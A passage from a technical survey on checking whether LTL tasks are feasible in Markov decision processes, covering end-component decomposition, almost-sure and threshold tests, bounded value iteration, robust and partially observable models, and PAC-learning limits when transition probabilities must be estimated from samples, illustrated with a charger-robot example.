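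Bansal and Singh describe the classical algorithm for finding the components. It first splits the graph into strongly connected components, the largest sets of states that can all reach one another. In each set, it removes every action that could lead outside it, along with any state that has no actions left. These removals can break a set apart, so the algorithm repeats both steps on what remains until there is nothing more to remove.

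In the charger example, the environment state alone identifies each product state. The strongly connected sets are {i}, {s0, s1, c} and {pit}. The only action at i leads out of its set, so the algorithm discards i. In the second set, the action "short" might lead to the pit, so the algorithm removes it. The other three actions still connect the states in a cycle, since "long" leads from s0 to s1, "go" from s1 to c, and "return" from c to s0. None of these actions can lead outside the set, so it is a maximal end component, and it is accepting because it contains c. The pit is also a maximal end component, but it contains no accepting state.

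With a Rabin automaton, checking only the maximal end components can give a false negative. Suppose the task is F G *home*, and the robot can move between two rooms, home and away, or stay where it is. The whole product is one maximal end component. It fails the check because it contains the "away" state, which an accepted run may visit only finitely often. But deleting "away" and decomposing the rest leaves a smaller end component in which the robot stays home forever, and that component is accepting. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) defines accepting end components for Rabin automata in a way that includes these smaller ones.

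*Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of deletion for conditions of the form "if requests of this type keep coming, so do the matching grants". If a component contains requests of some type but no matching grant, the algorithm deletes those request states and decomposes what remains.

### From possible to almost sure

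The third step searches backward from the accepting components, repeatedly adding every state with an action that might lead into the set so far, until there are no more to add. In the charger example, the search never adds the pit, but it adds i because "start" might lead to s0. The task is therefore feasible from i by the weakest standard, a probability above zero of satisfying it.

For probability one, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, give a deletion loop for a more general model with uncertain probabilities. For an ordinary MDP, with the accepting components as the target, it comes down to this:

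1. Mark every state that can't reach the target at all.
2. Mark every other state where each available action might lead to a marked state, and repeat until there are no more.
3. Delete the marked states, and delete every remaining action that might lead to one of them.
4. Start again, and stop when the first step marks nothing.

For the charger robot, the first round marks the pit, then marks i because its only action might lead there, and also deletes "short". The second round marks nothing, so the almost-sure region is s0, s1 and c.

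A small example from Asadi and colleagues shows that one round isn't always enough. Without the uncertainty in their version, it has four rooms in a row and an exit. In the first three rooms, the action "advance" leads to the exit half the time and otherwise to the next room. The agent can also stay put in rooms 1 and 2, and can only stay put in room 4. The first round deletes room 4, which has no way to the exit, and room 3, whose only action might lead to room 4. It also removes "advance" from room 2, because that action might lead to room 3, and this leaves room 2 with no way to the exit. The second round deletes room 2 and the third deletes room 1. From room 1 the agent can reach the exit with probability 7/8, but no policy makes it certain.

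When the loop ends, every remaining state has a path to the target, and none of the remaining actions can lead to a deleted state. Suppose there are $n$ states and every transition on these paths has probability at least $p$. From any remaining state, the agent then reaches the target within $n$ steps with probability at least $p^n$. If it fails, it is still in a remaining state and can try again. The chance of failing $k$ times in a row is at most $(1-p^n)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows.

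This argument holds for any $p$ above zero, so the almost-sure test uses only the graph. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2018) make the same point in *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems*, noting that a run that returns to a random choice infinitely often almost surely takes each of its outcomes infinitely often. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that the set of states with value 0 doesn't depend on the probabilities either.

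If "go" succeeded with probability 0.001 instead of 0.5, the almost-sure region would stay the same, although the robot would need a thousand attempts per trip on average instead of two. But if "go" still succeeded with probability 0.5 and also had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in the pit, the accepting component would disappear. The satisfaction probability would then be zero from every state, even though a robot starting at s0 would complete about 500,000 trips on average before falling. So, at least for tasks that last forever, deciding which events are impossible deserves more care than estimating the exact probabilities of the others.

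The number of states also has to be finite. In an endless corridor, an agent that steps towards the door with probability 0.5 and away from it otherwise will almost surely reach it. If the probability of stepping towards the door is 0.4 instead, the graph is the same, but an agent one step from the door reaches it with probability only 2/3.

### How long the graph steps take

For a graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges, Chatterjee and colleagues give $m \cdot n^{2/3}$ as the earlier bound for finding the maximal end components. Their randomised algorithm from 2019 has an expected running time of $m$ times a power of $\log n$. With a million vertices, $n^{2/3}$ is 10,000, so the difference is considerable in theory. *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (2013) gives another bound, $n \cdot 2^k \cdot k^{2.38}$, where the treewidth $k$ measures how far the graph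 is from being a tree. This bound is useful only when $k$ is small.

Once the maximal end components are known, the almost-sure test adds only linear time. The designer merges each component into a single state and keeps only the actions that might leave it. One round of the deletion loop is then enough. In the four-room example, merging removes the option to stay in rooms 1 and 2, so the first round deletes rooms 3, 2 and 1 in turn.

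To check $k$ separate goals on the same map, a designer computes the decomposition once and then needs linear time for each goal. The 2018 paper proves, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, that no algorithm can solve this problem in much less than $k \cdot m$ time in general. Checking whether the $k$ goals can be reached in a fixed order is easier, because the extra time grows only with the total size of the goal sets.

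Large products may not fit in memory as lists of states. Symbolic algorithms instead store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compact encoding of yes-or-no functions, and their running time is measured in set operations. *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (Chatterjee, 2021) reduces the worst case from about $n^2$ such operations to about $n^{1.5}$. Bansal and Singh's algorithm keeps the $n^2$ bound but deletes useless actions while it is still splitting the graph, so that later splits don't process them again. On 368 benchmarks with a limit of 240 seconds each, it solved 19 more than its closest competitor, the classical algorithm, and was 3.81 times as fast on average on the 149 that both solved. By these figures, more than half of the benchmarks remained unsolved, so a polynomial-time test can still be impractical if the product is large enough.

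### The best probability

If the start is in neither the almost-sure region $X$ nor the set $Z$ of states with no path to it, the designer needs numbers. As Palasamudram and colleagues point out, the best satisfaction probability is the best probability of reaching $X$. It satisfies

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in X,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \in Z,\\ \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

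where $s$ now ranges over product states and $P$ is the product's transition function. The equation can have several solutions, and the true values are the smallest. Linear programming finds them by minimising the sum of all $V(s)$ subject to

$$V(s) \ge \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s') \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

with the values on $X$ and $Z$ fixed at 1 and 0. The constraints stop each value from falling below what the best action achieves, and the minimisation stops it from being any higher. Linear programs have polynomial-time algorithms, so an exact answer to the threshold question takes polynomial time in the size of the product.

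In the charger example only i is left to compute:

$$V(\mathrm{i}) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8.$$

A required probability of 0.9 is therefore infeasible from i, but 0.8 is feasible, and the policy that achieves it takes "long" at every visit to s0. Under this policy, the chance of failure comes entirely from the first action, where the robot has no alternative. If it started at s0, it could satisfy the task with probability one.

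Fu and Topcu work through an eight-state textbook model in which the agent must keep returning to one particular state. The maximum probability of satisfying the task is 1 from that state, 0 from one other, and between 0.22 and 0.5 from the remaining six. From the starting state it is about 0.224. The graph steps alone would show only that this probability is above 0 and below 1, but a designer choosing between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 needs the number itself.

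### A reachable accepting state is not enough

Suppose a rockfall closes the long way, so that "short" is the only action at s0. The robot still reaches the charger at least once with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, and at least ten times with probability $0.8 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.28. On average, it visits the charger 7.2 times per run.

The best satisfaction probability is nevertheless 0. The states s0 and c can still reach each other, but "short" might lead to the pit, so the decomposition removes that action. State s0 then has no actions left and drops out. "Return" now leads outside the set, so c drops out as well. The only remaining end component is the pit, which isn't accepting. The robot almost surely falls into the pit eventually, as it did when a wrong label closed the long way.

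The robot can reach an accepting state, and there is a loop through one, from s0 to c and back, but neither fact proves that the task is feasible. In an ordinary graph, where the agent chooses every move, a reachable loop through an accepting state would prove that it is. In an MDP, chance partly determines where each action leads, so the agent can stay on the loop forever only if every possible outcome of its actions keeps it in the component.

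Cai and colleagues point out that many learning methods with LTL-based rewards assume that the product has an accepting maximal end component. Their map with the walled-off region and the charger model without its long route both violate that assumption. When the transitions are known, the first two steps of the test show this before any training.

The shortened model is still useful for a finite task. If the robot needs only ten charges, the highest probability of satisfying the right formula is about 0.28 without the long way and 0.8 with it.

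### Why value iteration can stop at a wrong answer

For large products, tools often replace the linear program with value iteration, which starts with 1 on the target and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the equation for $V$ to every state. After $k$ rounds, each number is the highest probability of reaching the target within $k$ steps, so the numbers rise towards the true values and never exceed them. But *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) notes that it is impossible to tell from these numbers, at any round, how close they are to the true values.

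A common rule is to stop iterating once a round changes no estimate by more than a set tolerance. Consider a robot that waits at a gate. At each step the gate opens with probability 0.0001, the robot falls into a pit with probability 0.0001, and otherwise nothing happens. The true probability of getting through is 0.5, but the first round raises the estimate only from 0 to 0.0001. With a tolerance of 0.001, the iteration stops there, so a designer who requires a probability of 0.4 would wrongly reject the task. A smaller tolerance helps, but in this model the remaining error is always about 5,000 times the last change. In exact arithmetic, stopping early can make a feasible task look infeasible but not the reverse, because the estimates approach the true probabilities from below.

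Computing upper bounds as well solves this problem, starting from 1 everywhere except in states that can't reach the target. The true value always lies between the lower and upper bounds, so the gap between them shows the designer how much uncertainty is left. At the gate, both bounds converge to 0.5.

End components can prevent the upper bound from converging. Give the charger robot a second action at i, "wait", which leaves it at i. The best probability is still 0.8, since waiting forever never charges anything. But the equation is now

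$$V(\mathrm{i}) = \max\{0.8,\; V(\mathrm{i})\},$$

and every number from 0.8 to 1 solves it. The lower bound rises to 0.8, while the upper bound starts at 1 and stays there. A demand for 0.9 would remain undecided however long the program ran.

*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) states that the limit of the upper bounds can differ from the true value exactly when end components are present. In a two-state example from *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023), each state's upper bound stays at 1 only because the other's does. The error can also spread to states outside the component. In an example from Palasamudram and colleagues, the lower and upper bounds at the start state settle at 0.5 and 1 because one of its successors lies in such a component.

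Merging each maximal end component into one state, as in the fast version of the almost-sure test, solves the problem. The merged state keeps only the actions that might leave the component. If there are none and the component isn't part of the target, its value is 0. For the charger robot, merging removes "wait" and leaves "start", and the upper bound drops to 0.8 in the next round. Merging doesn't change the true values, because an agent inside an end component can almost surely reach any exit. This method is called bounded value iteration or interval iteration.

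A feasibility test can stop before the bounds meet. Once the lower bound reaches the required probability, the task is feasible, and once the upper bound falls below it, the task is infeasible. If the true value exactly equals the requirement, the bounds may keep closing in forever without settling the question, and the designer needs an exact method such as solving the linear program in rational arithmetic. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presents a faster way to narrow the bounds. Its algorithm guesses a value for a state, tests whether the guess is a lower or an upper bound, and at least halves the interval each time.

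A policy that always picks an action with the highest value can still fail, even when the values are correct. With "wait" available, both actions at i have the value 0.8, so such a policy might pick "wait" forever and satisfy the task with probability 0. The policy also has to make progress towards the target, for instance by following the exits of the merged components.

### Hidden states and uncertain transitions

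Everything so far assumes that the agent sees its state and that the transition probabilities are exact. Dropping either assumption makes the test harder.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations that may not identify its state. To test whether some policy reaches a goal almost surely, an algorithm can track the set of states the agent might be in. The running time is exponential because the number of such sets grows from 31 with five states to about $10^{15}$ with 50. No algorithm can decide every threshold question for POMDPs.

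In a robust MDP, each action has a set of possible probability distributions instead of one. The environment picks one from the set at every step, and the policy has to meet its standard whatever the pick. If "start" can send the charger robot into the pit with any probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the guaranteed value at i is 0.7. If "go" can succeed with any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the almost-sure region doesn't change. But if the range for "go" includes 0, the environment can hold the robot at s1 forever, and the guaranteed value is 0 from every state.

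The deletion loop of Asadi and colleagues answers the almost-sure question for this model. For reaching a target, the number of checks it needs grows at most with the cube of the number of states. Each check determines whether the agent or the environment can force a positive chance of entering a given set in one step. They tested the loop on slippery grids of up to 80 by 80 cells and on standard models of up to 10,000 states. Within 60 seconds it solved 426 of 432 cases, while an earlier method solved 81 of the 288 to which it applied. For parity conditions, a simple algorithm solved all 135 of their test cases, while one with a better worst case solved 120.

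For thresholds, *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends bounded value iteration, including the treatment of end components, to robust MDPs. End components are harder to treat when an opponent chooses the moves in some states. *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games* (2020) explains that an end component then can't simply be collapsed into one state, because the two players may want different exits.

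*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust POMDPs and games with hidden information can be translated into each other in polynomial time when the sets of distributions are polytopes and independent across states and actions. It uses this to transfer complexity results from games. The table combines its results with those for ordinary MDPs, with sizes measured on the product.

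| Model | Reach a goal, or return to it forever, almost surely | Any parity condition almost surely | Reach a goal with probability at least $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Robust MDP | polynomial | in NP and coNP | in NP and coNP |
| Robust POMDP, only the agent has limited sight | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| Robust POMDP, both sides have limited sight | open | undecidable | undecidable |

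"In NP and coNP" means that yes and no answers both have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, though nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding them. For an EXPTIME-complete problem, no polynomial-time algorithm exists. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer every case. An ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP in which each set contains a single distribution, so the algorithms in the third row also apply to it, but the negative results don't necessarily apply. The 2013 paper on POMDPs named in the first section shows that the almost-sure parity question is decidable in exponential time if the designer considers only policies with finite memory. This restriction is modest in practice, since any policy that runs on a real machine has finite memory.

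A designer may instead have a short list of candidate models, one of which is true and stays true for the whole run. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) shows that deciding whether one policy reaches the target almost surely in all of them is PSPACE-complete, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely. Testing each candidate separately isn't sufficient. The two environments from Yang, Littman and Carbin, with the goal and trap actions swapped, would each pass, but the agent can't tell which one it is in until it has reached the goal or the trap. The highest probability of reaching the goal that a policy can guarantee in both environments is 0.5, by choosing between the actions at random.

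The harshest environment is an opponent who picks the outcome of every chance event. Chatterjee and colleagues (2018) give the example of a state from which the next move leads either to the goal or back to the previous state. If chance decides, the agent reaches the goal almost surely, but an opponent can send it back forever. The charger robot's attempts at s1 have the same structure. An opponent could make every "go" fail and every "short" end in the pit, so the robot would have no winning region. Deciding who wins such a reachability game takes only linear time, less than the best known bound for the almost-sure question in MDPs at the time of that paper. But the answer can be far too pessimistic if the real environment is random.

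## Testing from samples when the probabilities are unknown

The transition probabilities are often unknown, but the tester can estimate them using a simulator or the robot itself by choosing actions, recording where they lead, and starting again. With enough recordings, the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities. Running the previous section's test on the estimated model works for a task with a deadline, but for a task that lasts forever, it can give the wrong answer however accurate the estimate is.

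### The transition nobody has seen

Suppose the long way in the charger example is closed again, so that "short" is the only action at s0, and let $p$ be the unknown probability that it ends in the pit. If $p = 0$, a robot that starts at s0 travels between s0 and the charger forever, and its satisfaction probability is 1. If $p > 0$, the previous section's result applies and the satisfaction probability is 0. An error of one in a million in the estimate of $p$ can therefore change the computed satisfaction probability from its true value of 0 to 1.

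If the robot has a 0.001 probability of falling on each trip, it needs $n$ trips with $0.999^n \le 0.05$, or $n = 2{,}995$, to have a 95% chance of falling at least once. If it makes all of these trips without falling, the tester has good evidence that the probability of a fall, $p$, is below 0.001. But the task is just as infeasible with $p = 0.0005$, and equally good evidence against that value takes 5,990 trips.

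A more sophisticated rule has the same problem. Suppose a rule takes $N$ samples and returns "feasible" with probability at least 0.95 when $p = 0$. Now let $p = 0.01/N$. With probability at least 0.99, the robot doesn't fall in any of the $N$ samples, and the data are the same as they would be with $p = 0$. The rule therefore returns "feasible" with probability at least 0.94, although the true satisfaction probability is 0.

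*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) traces the difficulty to a lack of robustness. In the paper, a specification is robust if any optimal policy for a sufficiently accurate estimate of the model is nearly optimal in the real one. Discounted rewards are robust because distant steps count for so little that small errors can't build up. The paper shows with an example that safety rules are not robust. The best policy in the example always picks the same action and satisfies the rule with probability 1. If two transition probabilities drop from 1 to $1-\delta$, however small $\delta$ is, every optimal policy picks the other action, which satisfies the rule with probability 0 in the original model.

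### Which formulas can be learned

A probably approximately correct (PAC) algorithm takes an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and an error probability $\delta$, and returns a policy after a bounded number of samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that policy's satisfaction probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Yang and colleagues require the bound to be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that an LTL formula has such an algorithm that works in every environment if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether it is satisfied.

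The proof starts from the first section's two environments with the goal and trap actions swapped. A learner can't tell them apart until it has seen a move out of the starting state, which each try produces with probability $p$. For small $\varepsilon$ no policy is nearly optimal in both, so in at least one of them a learner that has seen no move fails with probability at least ½. The chance of seeing no move in $N$ samples is at least $(1-p)^N$. To keep the overall failure probability at or below $\delta$, the learner therefore needs

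$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.001$, the bound is 2,302 samples, somewhat fewer than 2,995 because a learner that has seen nothing can still guess correctly. The bound grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, and the learner doesn't know $p$, so no number of samples chosen in advance is enough for every $p$.

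To extend the argument beyond "reach the goal", Yang and colleagues look for an infinite run in which a detour at any point could reverse the verdict. In the charger task, a robot that alternates between s0 and the charger satisfies the formula, but a fall at any moment would make the run fail. The proof labels the states of the two environments so that one exit continues the original run forever and the other produces the detour. Learning the formula is then exactly as hard as learning which action reaches the goal. A formula has a satisfying run of this kind if it is outside the guarantee class, and a violating one if it is outside the safety class. Only finitary formulas belong to both classes, so every non-finitary formula has at least one such run.

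The theorem also covers learners that can sample any action in any state without first having to reach it. A simulator that can start in any state saves time but doesn't restore the guarantee.

For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues reduce the task to maximising a reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms exist. A rare transition barely affects the answer because it has few chances to occur. If the charger robot needs only ten trips and $p = 0.0001$, ignoring the pit changes the answer by at most 0.001.

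The theorem covers only finding a good policy, not deciding whether one exists. In both environments of the pair, some policy succeeds with probability one, so a tester who answered "feasible" without taking any samples would be right both times. The charger loop shows that deciding is impossible too, because feasibility there depends on whether an unseen transition exists.

Yang and colleagues also ran 15 learning algorithms, combining five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learners. In the goal-or-trap environment, they varied $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each $p$, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best rose from 0 towards 1 with more samples, but smaller values of $p$ required more samples for the same rise. Someone who doesn't know $p$ therefore can't tell from the number of samples how likely the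 learned policy is to be near the best.

At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. Their proof uses a base model and two variants. In each variant, a transition that is certain in the base model fails with a tiny probability, and no policy is nearly optimal in both variants. Suppose that, with probability 0.9, at most $N$ of the policies an algorithm ever outputs are not nearly optimal. They make the failures so rare that, with probability at least 0.9, the algorithm sees none in its first $2N+1$ steps. Its data then look like data from the base model. So if the algorithm runs on the base model, most of the policies it outputs in those steps must be nearly optimal for the first variant with probability at least 0.8, and the same must hold for the second variant. These two events can't both happen, so their probabilities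 can't add up to 1.6.

The two results differ mainly in scope. Alur and colleagues show that some safety specification can't be learned, whereas Yang and colleagues show this for every non-finitary formula, which lets them say exactly where the boundary of learnability lies. Alur and colleagues also use a narrower class of safety specifications, with rules of the form "always stay in these states". Their algorithm outputs a policy at every step, and they bound the number of bad policies over an endless run, while Yang and colleagues bound the number of samples taken before the algorithm outputs a single good policy. By either count, the number of samples depends on a probability that the learner doesn't know.

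### Extra knowledge that restores a guarantee

Guarantees become possible again when the tester knows enough about the environment to rule out unknown transitions with arbitrarily low probability. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) classify settings by what the tester knows about the transitions. In a "grey box" setting, the tester knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In a "black box" setting, the tester doesn't know which transitions are possible, but may know $p_{\min}$, a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. If the tester knows neither the possible transitions nor $p_{\min}$, they note, finite samples can't give a PAC guarantee for reaching a goal without a deadline.

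A tester who knows which transitions are possible has the transition graph, and can run the first four steps of the previous section's test without samples. In the charger loop, the graph shows whether "short" can end in the pit. According to Perez and colleagues, Fu and Topcu's 2014 learning algorithm needs this graph. Yang and colleagues add that the algorithm's sample bound depends on how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state.

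Sampling is then necessary only for thresholds, but it can still take a long time. At the gate from the previous section, a robot has a 0.0001 probability per step of getting through and the same probability of falling into the pit. To estimate the robot's overall chance of getting through, with a margin of error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the tester has to watch about 385 robots either get through or fall. Each takes 5,000 steps on average, so the test takes about 1.9 million steps. The tester can't know this total in advance, but can see when the estimate is good enough.

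If the graph is unknown, $p_{\min}$ lets the tester infer from a long enough record that an unseen transition doesn't exist. Palasamudram and colleagues use this to detect end components. If an action could leave a candidate component, it would do so with probability at least $p_{\min}$, so the chance of missing the exit in $n$ tries is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. This falls below an allowed error $\delta$ once

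$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}.$$

With $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 29 tries of one action are enough. The charger loop contains two actions, "short" and "return". If each gets half of the allowed error, each action needs 36 tries, or 3,688 with $p_{\min} = 0.001$.

What remains is to bound the probabilities of the transitions that do exist. Palasamudram and colleagues take each observed frequency and subtract a margin,

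$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the robot has tried the action. The lower estimates then add up to less than 1. To compute a lower bound on the value, the method treats the leftover probability as leading to failure, and for an upper bound as leading to success. These rules come from a 2019 method by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, which uses $p_{\min}$ to give PAC guarantees for reaching a goal.

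Suppose the charger robot, with the long way open again, has tried "start" 1,000 times, reaching s0 on 800 of them and the pit on the other 200. With $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is about 0.043, so the lower estimates are 0.757 for s0 and 0.157 for the pit, with 0.086 left over. If the tester has already established that s0 has value 1 and the pit has value 0, the best satisfaction probability from i lies between 0.757 and 0.843. At 95% confidence, a required probability of 0.75 is therefore feasible and 0.9 is infeasible.

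The test can mislead if the assumed $p_{\min}$ is too high. Suppose the tester assumes 0.1 but the pit has probability 0.001. There is then about a 96% chance that the robot completes its 36 tries of "short" without falling, and the tester concludes that the loop is safe forever, although its true satisfaction probability is 0. The tester therefore has to justify $p_{\min}$ with something other than the data, such as the source code of a simulator that draws every random event from a short list of probabilities. For a robot on a real floor, $p_{\min}$ is much harder to justify.

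Perez and colleagues use a recurrence time instead of a probability. Fixing a policy turns the model into a Markov chain. The chain's $\varepsilon$-recurrence time is the smallest $T$ such that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of $T$ steps visits every state of some inescapable set twice. Once the chain enters an inescapable set, it stays there and keeps visiting every state in the set forever. For an MDP, $T$ is the maximum over all memoryless policies. So after $T$ steps, a run has usually visited all the states that it will keep visiting forever.

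In the charger loop with $p = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a robot that starts at i needs 41 steps to fall and visit the pit twice with probability 0.9. With $p = 0.001$, it needs about 4,160 steps. With $p = 0$, four steps are enough, because by then the robot has either fallen or gone round the loop. A tester who learns from a reliable source that $T$ is at most 41 can therefore conclude that $p$ is either zero or at least about 0.1. The bound on $T$ gives the same kind of information as $p_{\min}$, but it also reflects the layout of the environment.

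Palasamudram and colleagues list another such quantity, the expected conditional distance, which Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee used in 2024 to obtain PAC guarantees for reaching a goal. As its name suggests, it concerns how far away the goal is on runs that reach it. A bound on it, like a bound on the recurrence time, limits how long evidence of success can take to appear.

### Learning with a known recurrence time

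If the policy is already fixed, the recurrence time gives a simple test. Perez and colleagues run the policy many times for $T$ steps and check which set of states each run ends up circling in. A run counts as a success if this set meets the acceptance condition. After $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ runs, the share of successes is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true satisfaction probability with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this takes 738 runs. In the charger example, $T$ is then 55, so about 40,000 steps are enough to estimate one policy's satisfaction probability to within 0.1.

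To find a policy, Perez and colleagues developed an algorithm called ω-PAC. It estimates the product MDP and is optimistic about everything it hasn't yet measured:

1. Mark every state-action pair as unknown, and let each unknown pair lead to an imaginary accepting state that the run never leaves.
2. Compute an optimal memoryless policy for this optimistic model.
3. Run the policy in the real environment for $T$ steps from the start, updating the automaton's state along the way.
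4. Count the observed transitions. Once a pair has $k$ samples, mark it as known and replace the imaginary transition with the observed frequencies.
5. Repeat from the second step until every pair that matters within $T$ steps is known, then return the policy.

This optimism leads the robot to explore. In the charger example, "short" and "long" both appear at first to guarantee success. If the policy picks "short", the robot keeps taking it until this state-action pair has $k$ samples. The observed frequencies then include transitions to the pit, so the loop through "short" is no longer an accepting end component, and the next policy takes "long".

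Perez and colleagues set

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2\varepsilon'^2} \right\rceil, \qquad \varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon}{|S|\,T}, \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{|S|\,|A|}.$$

Each estimated probability is then accurate to within $\varepsilon'$, and errors this small change a policy's satisfaction probability by at most $3\varepsilon$. The returned policy is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof also gives a feasibility test, because the best value in the learned model is within $3\varepsilon$ of the true best value. A threshold is feasible if it is more than $3\varepsilon$ below the learned model's best value, and infeasible if it is more than $3\varepsilon$ above it.

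The first experiment is a small grid with a trap, in which the agent must keep visiting two particular cells. Each move goes in one of two neighbouring directions with probability 0.4 each and fails with probability 0.2. The product has 12 states and 4 actions, and $T = 19$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the algorithm took about 40 minutes, and every policy it returned was optimal. The formula requires $k$, the number of samples of each state-action pair, to be about 71 million, and this guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of the best. The second experiment is a chain of eight states, with 20 runs for each of several values of $k$. Here too, a much smaller $k$ than the formula requires was typically enough. The algorithm evidently does better than its guarantee, but the guarantee no longer applies if a tester uses a smaller $k$.

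The larger practical problem is where $T$ comes from. If the tester knows only $p_{\min}$, Perez and colleagues give the bound

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\left(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\right)}.$$

The bound assumes the worst case, in which a run has to pass through every state in one particular order and each step has probability $p_{\min}$. For 5 states, $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is about 3 million steps. The charger model has these same values, but its actual recurrence time is 41. Because $k$ grows with the square of $T$, using the bound greatly increases the number of samples required. With two actions per state and $\delta = 0.1$, $T = 41$ requires about 11 million samples of each state-action pair, while $T = 3$ million requires about $6 \times 10^{16}$, so a guarantee that relies on this bound is only theoretical even for five states. Even with that many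 samples, the policy's success probability can fall short of the best possible by $6\varepsilon = 0.6$. For a task whose best probability is 0.8, the policy is therefore guaranteed to succeed only with probability at least 0.2.

### Guessing the smallest probability in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues remove the need to know $p_{\min}$ by guessing it, with a smaller guess at each stage. Their algorithm handles the task of reaching a goal, and the product construction reduces other LTL tasks to this one. In stage $k$, the algorithm assumes that every nonzero probability is at least $1/2^k$ and sets both the accuracy $\varepsilon_k$ and the error probability $\delta_k$ to $1/2^k$. It then simulates the environment, merges the detected end components, computes lower and upper bounds on the values by bounded value iteration, and extracts a policy.

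The assumption may be false in the early stages, but it is true from the first stage in which $1/2^k \le p_{\min}$. From then on, with enough simulations, the policy is within $\varepsilon_k$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta_k$. A finite model has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once $\varepsilon_k$ is smaller than this gap, any policy within $\varepsilon_k$ of the best must be optimal. Since the error probabilities $1/2^k$ have a finite sum, with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

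For the task of reaching the charger once from i, optimal policies are guaranteed from the fourth stage, where the guess and the accuracy are both 1/16. This is the first guess below the model's smallest probability, 0.1. It is also the first accuracy finer than 0.08, the gap between the long way's success probability of 0.8 and the short way's 0.72. But the learner can't work out this stage because it doesn't know the probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the gap, using the denominators of the transition probabilities. For a model of this size with denominators of at most 10, the bound is about $10^{-29}$, which guarantees optimal policies only from stage 97.

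In theory, each stage also needs a very large number of simulations. The paper's lower bound on the chance of seeing the rarest transition in one simulation is $(\mu p_k/|A|)^{|S|}$, where $\mu$ is the share of random moves and $p_k$ is the current guess. At stage 4 of the charger example, this bound is about 3 in 100 million even if every move is random.

In practice, the method found optimal policies long before its bounds converged. Palasamudram and colleagues ran an implementation, adjusted for speed, on nine standard benchmarks with ten trials each. In the median benchmark, the learned policy's measured success rate settled at stage 2. On a benchmark about philosophers sharing forks, where the best achievable probability of success is 1, the success rate also settled at stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

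This delay matters more for a feasibility test than for control. On another benchmark, a model of a network protocol, the best probability of reaching the goal is 0, and the policy's success rate was correctly 0. But a learner that had failed to find a reachable goal would produce the same rate. Only a low upper bound distinguishes the two cases, and the algorithm's bounds are reliable only once its guess has fallen below the true $p_{\min}$. If the value isn't exactly at the threshold, a tester who takes a verdict after each stage will almost surely settle on the right one eventually, but can't tell at any given stage whether that has happened yet.

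### Certifying a policy already in hand

Sometimes the designer already has a policy and wants proof that it works. Such a proof would also show that the task is feasible. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether samples alone can prove that a policy reaches a target set with probability one.

Their certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a function $V$ that gives every state a rank of zero or more and satisfies, at every state outside the target,

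$$V(s) \ge \mathbb{E}[V(s')] + \varepsilon$$

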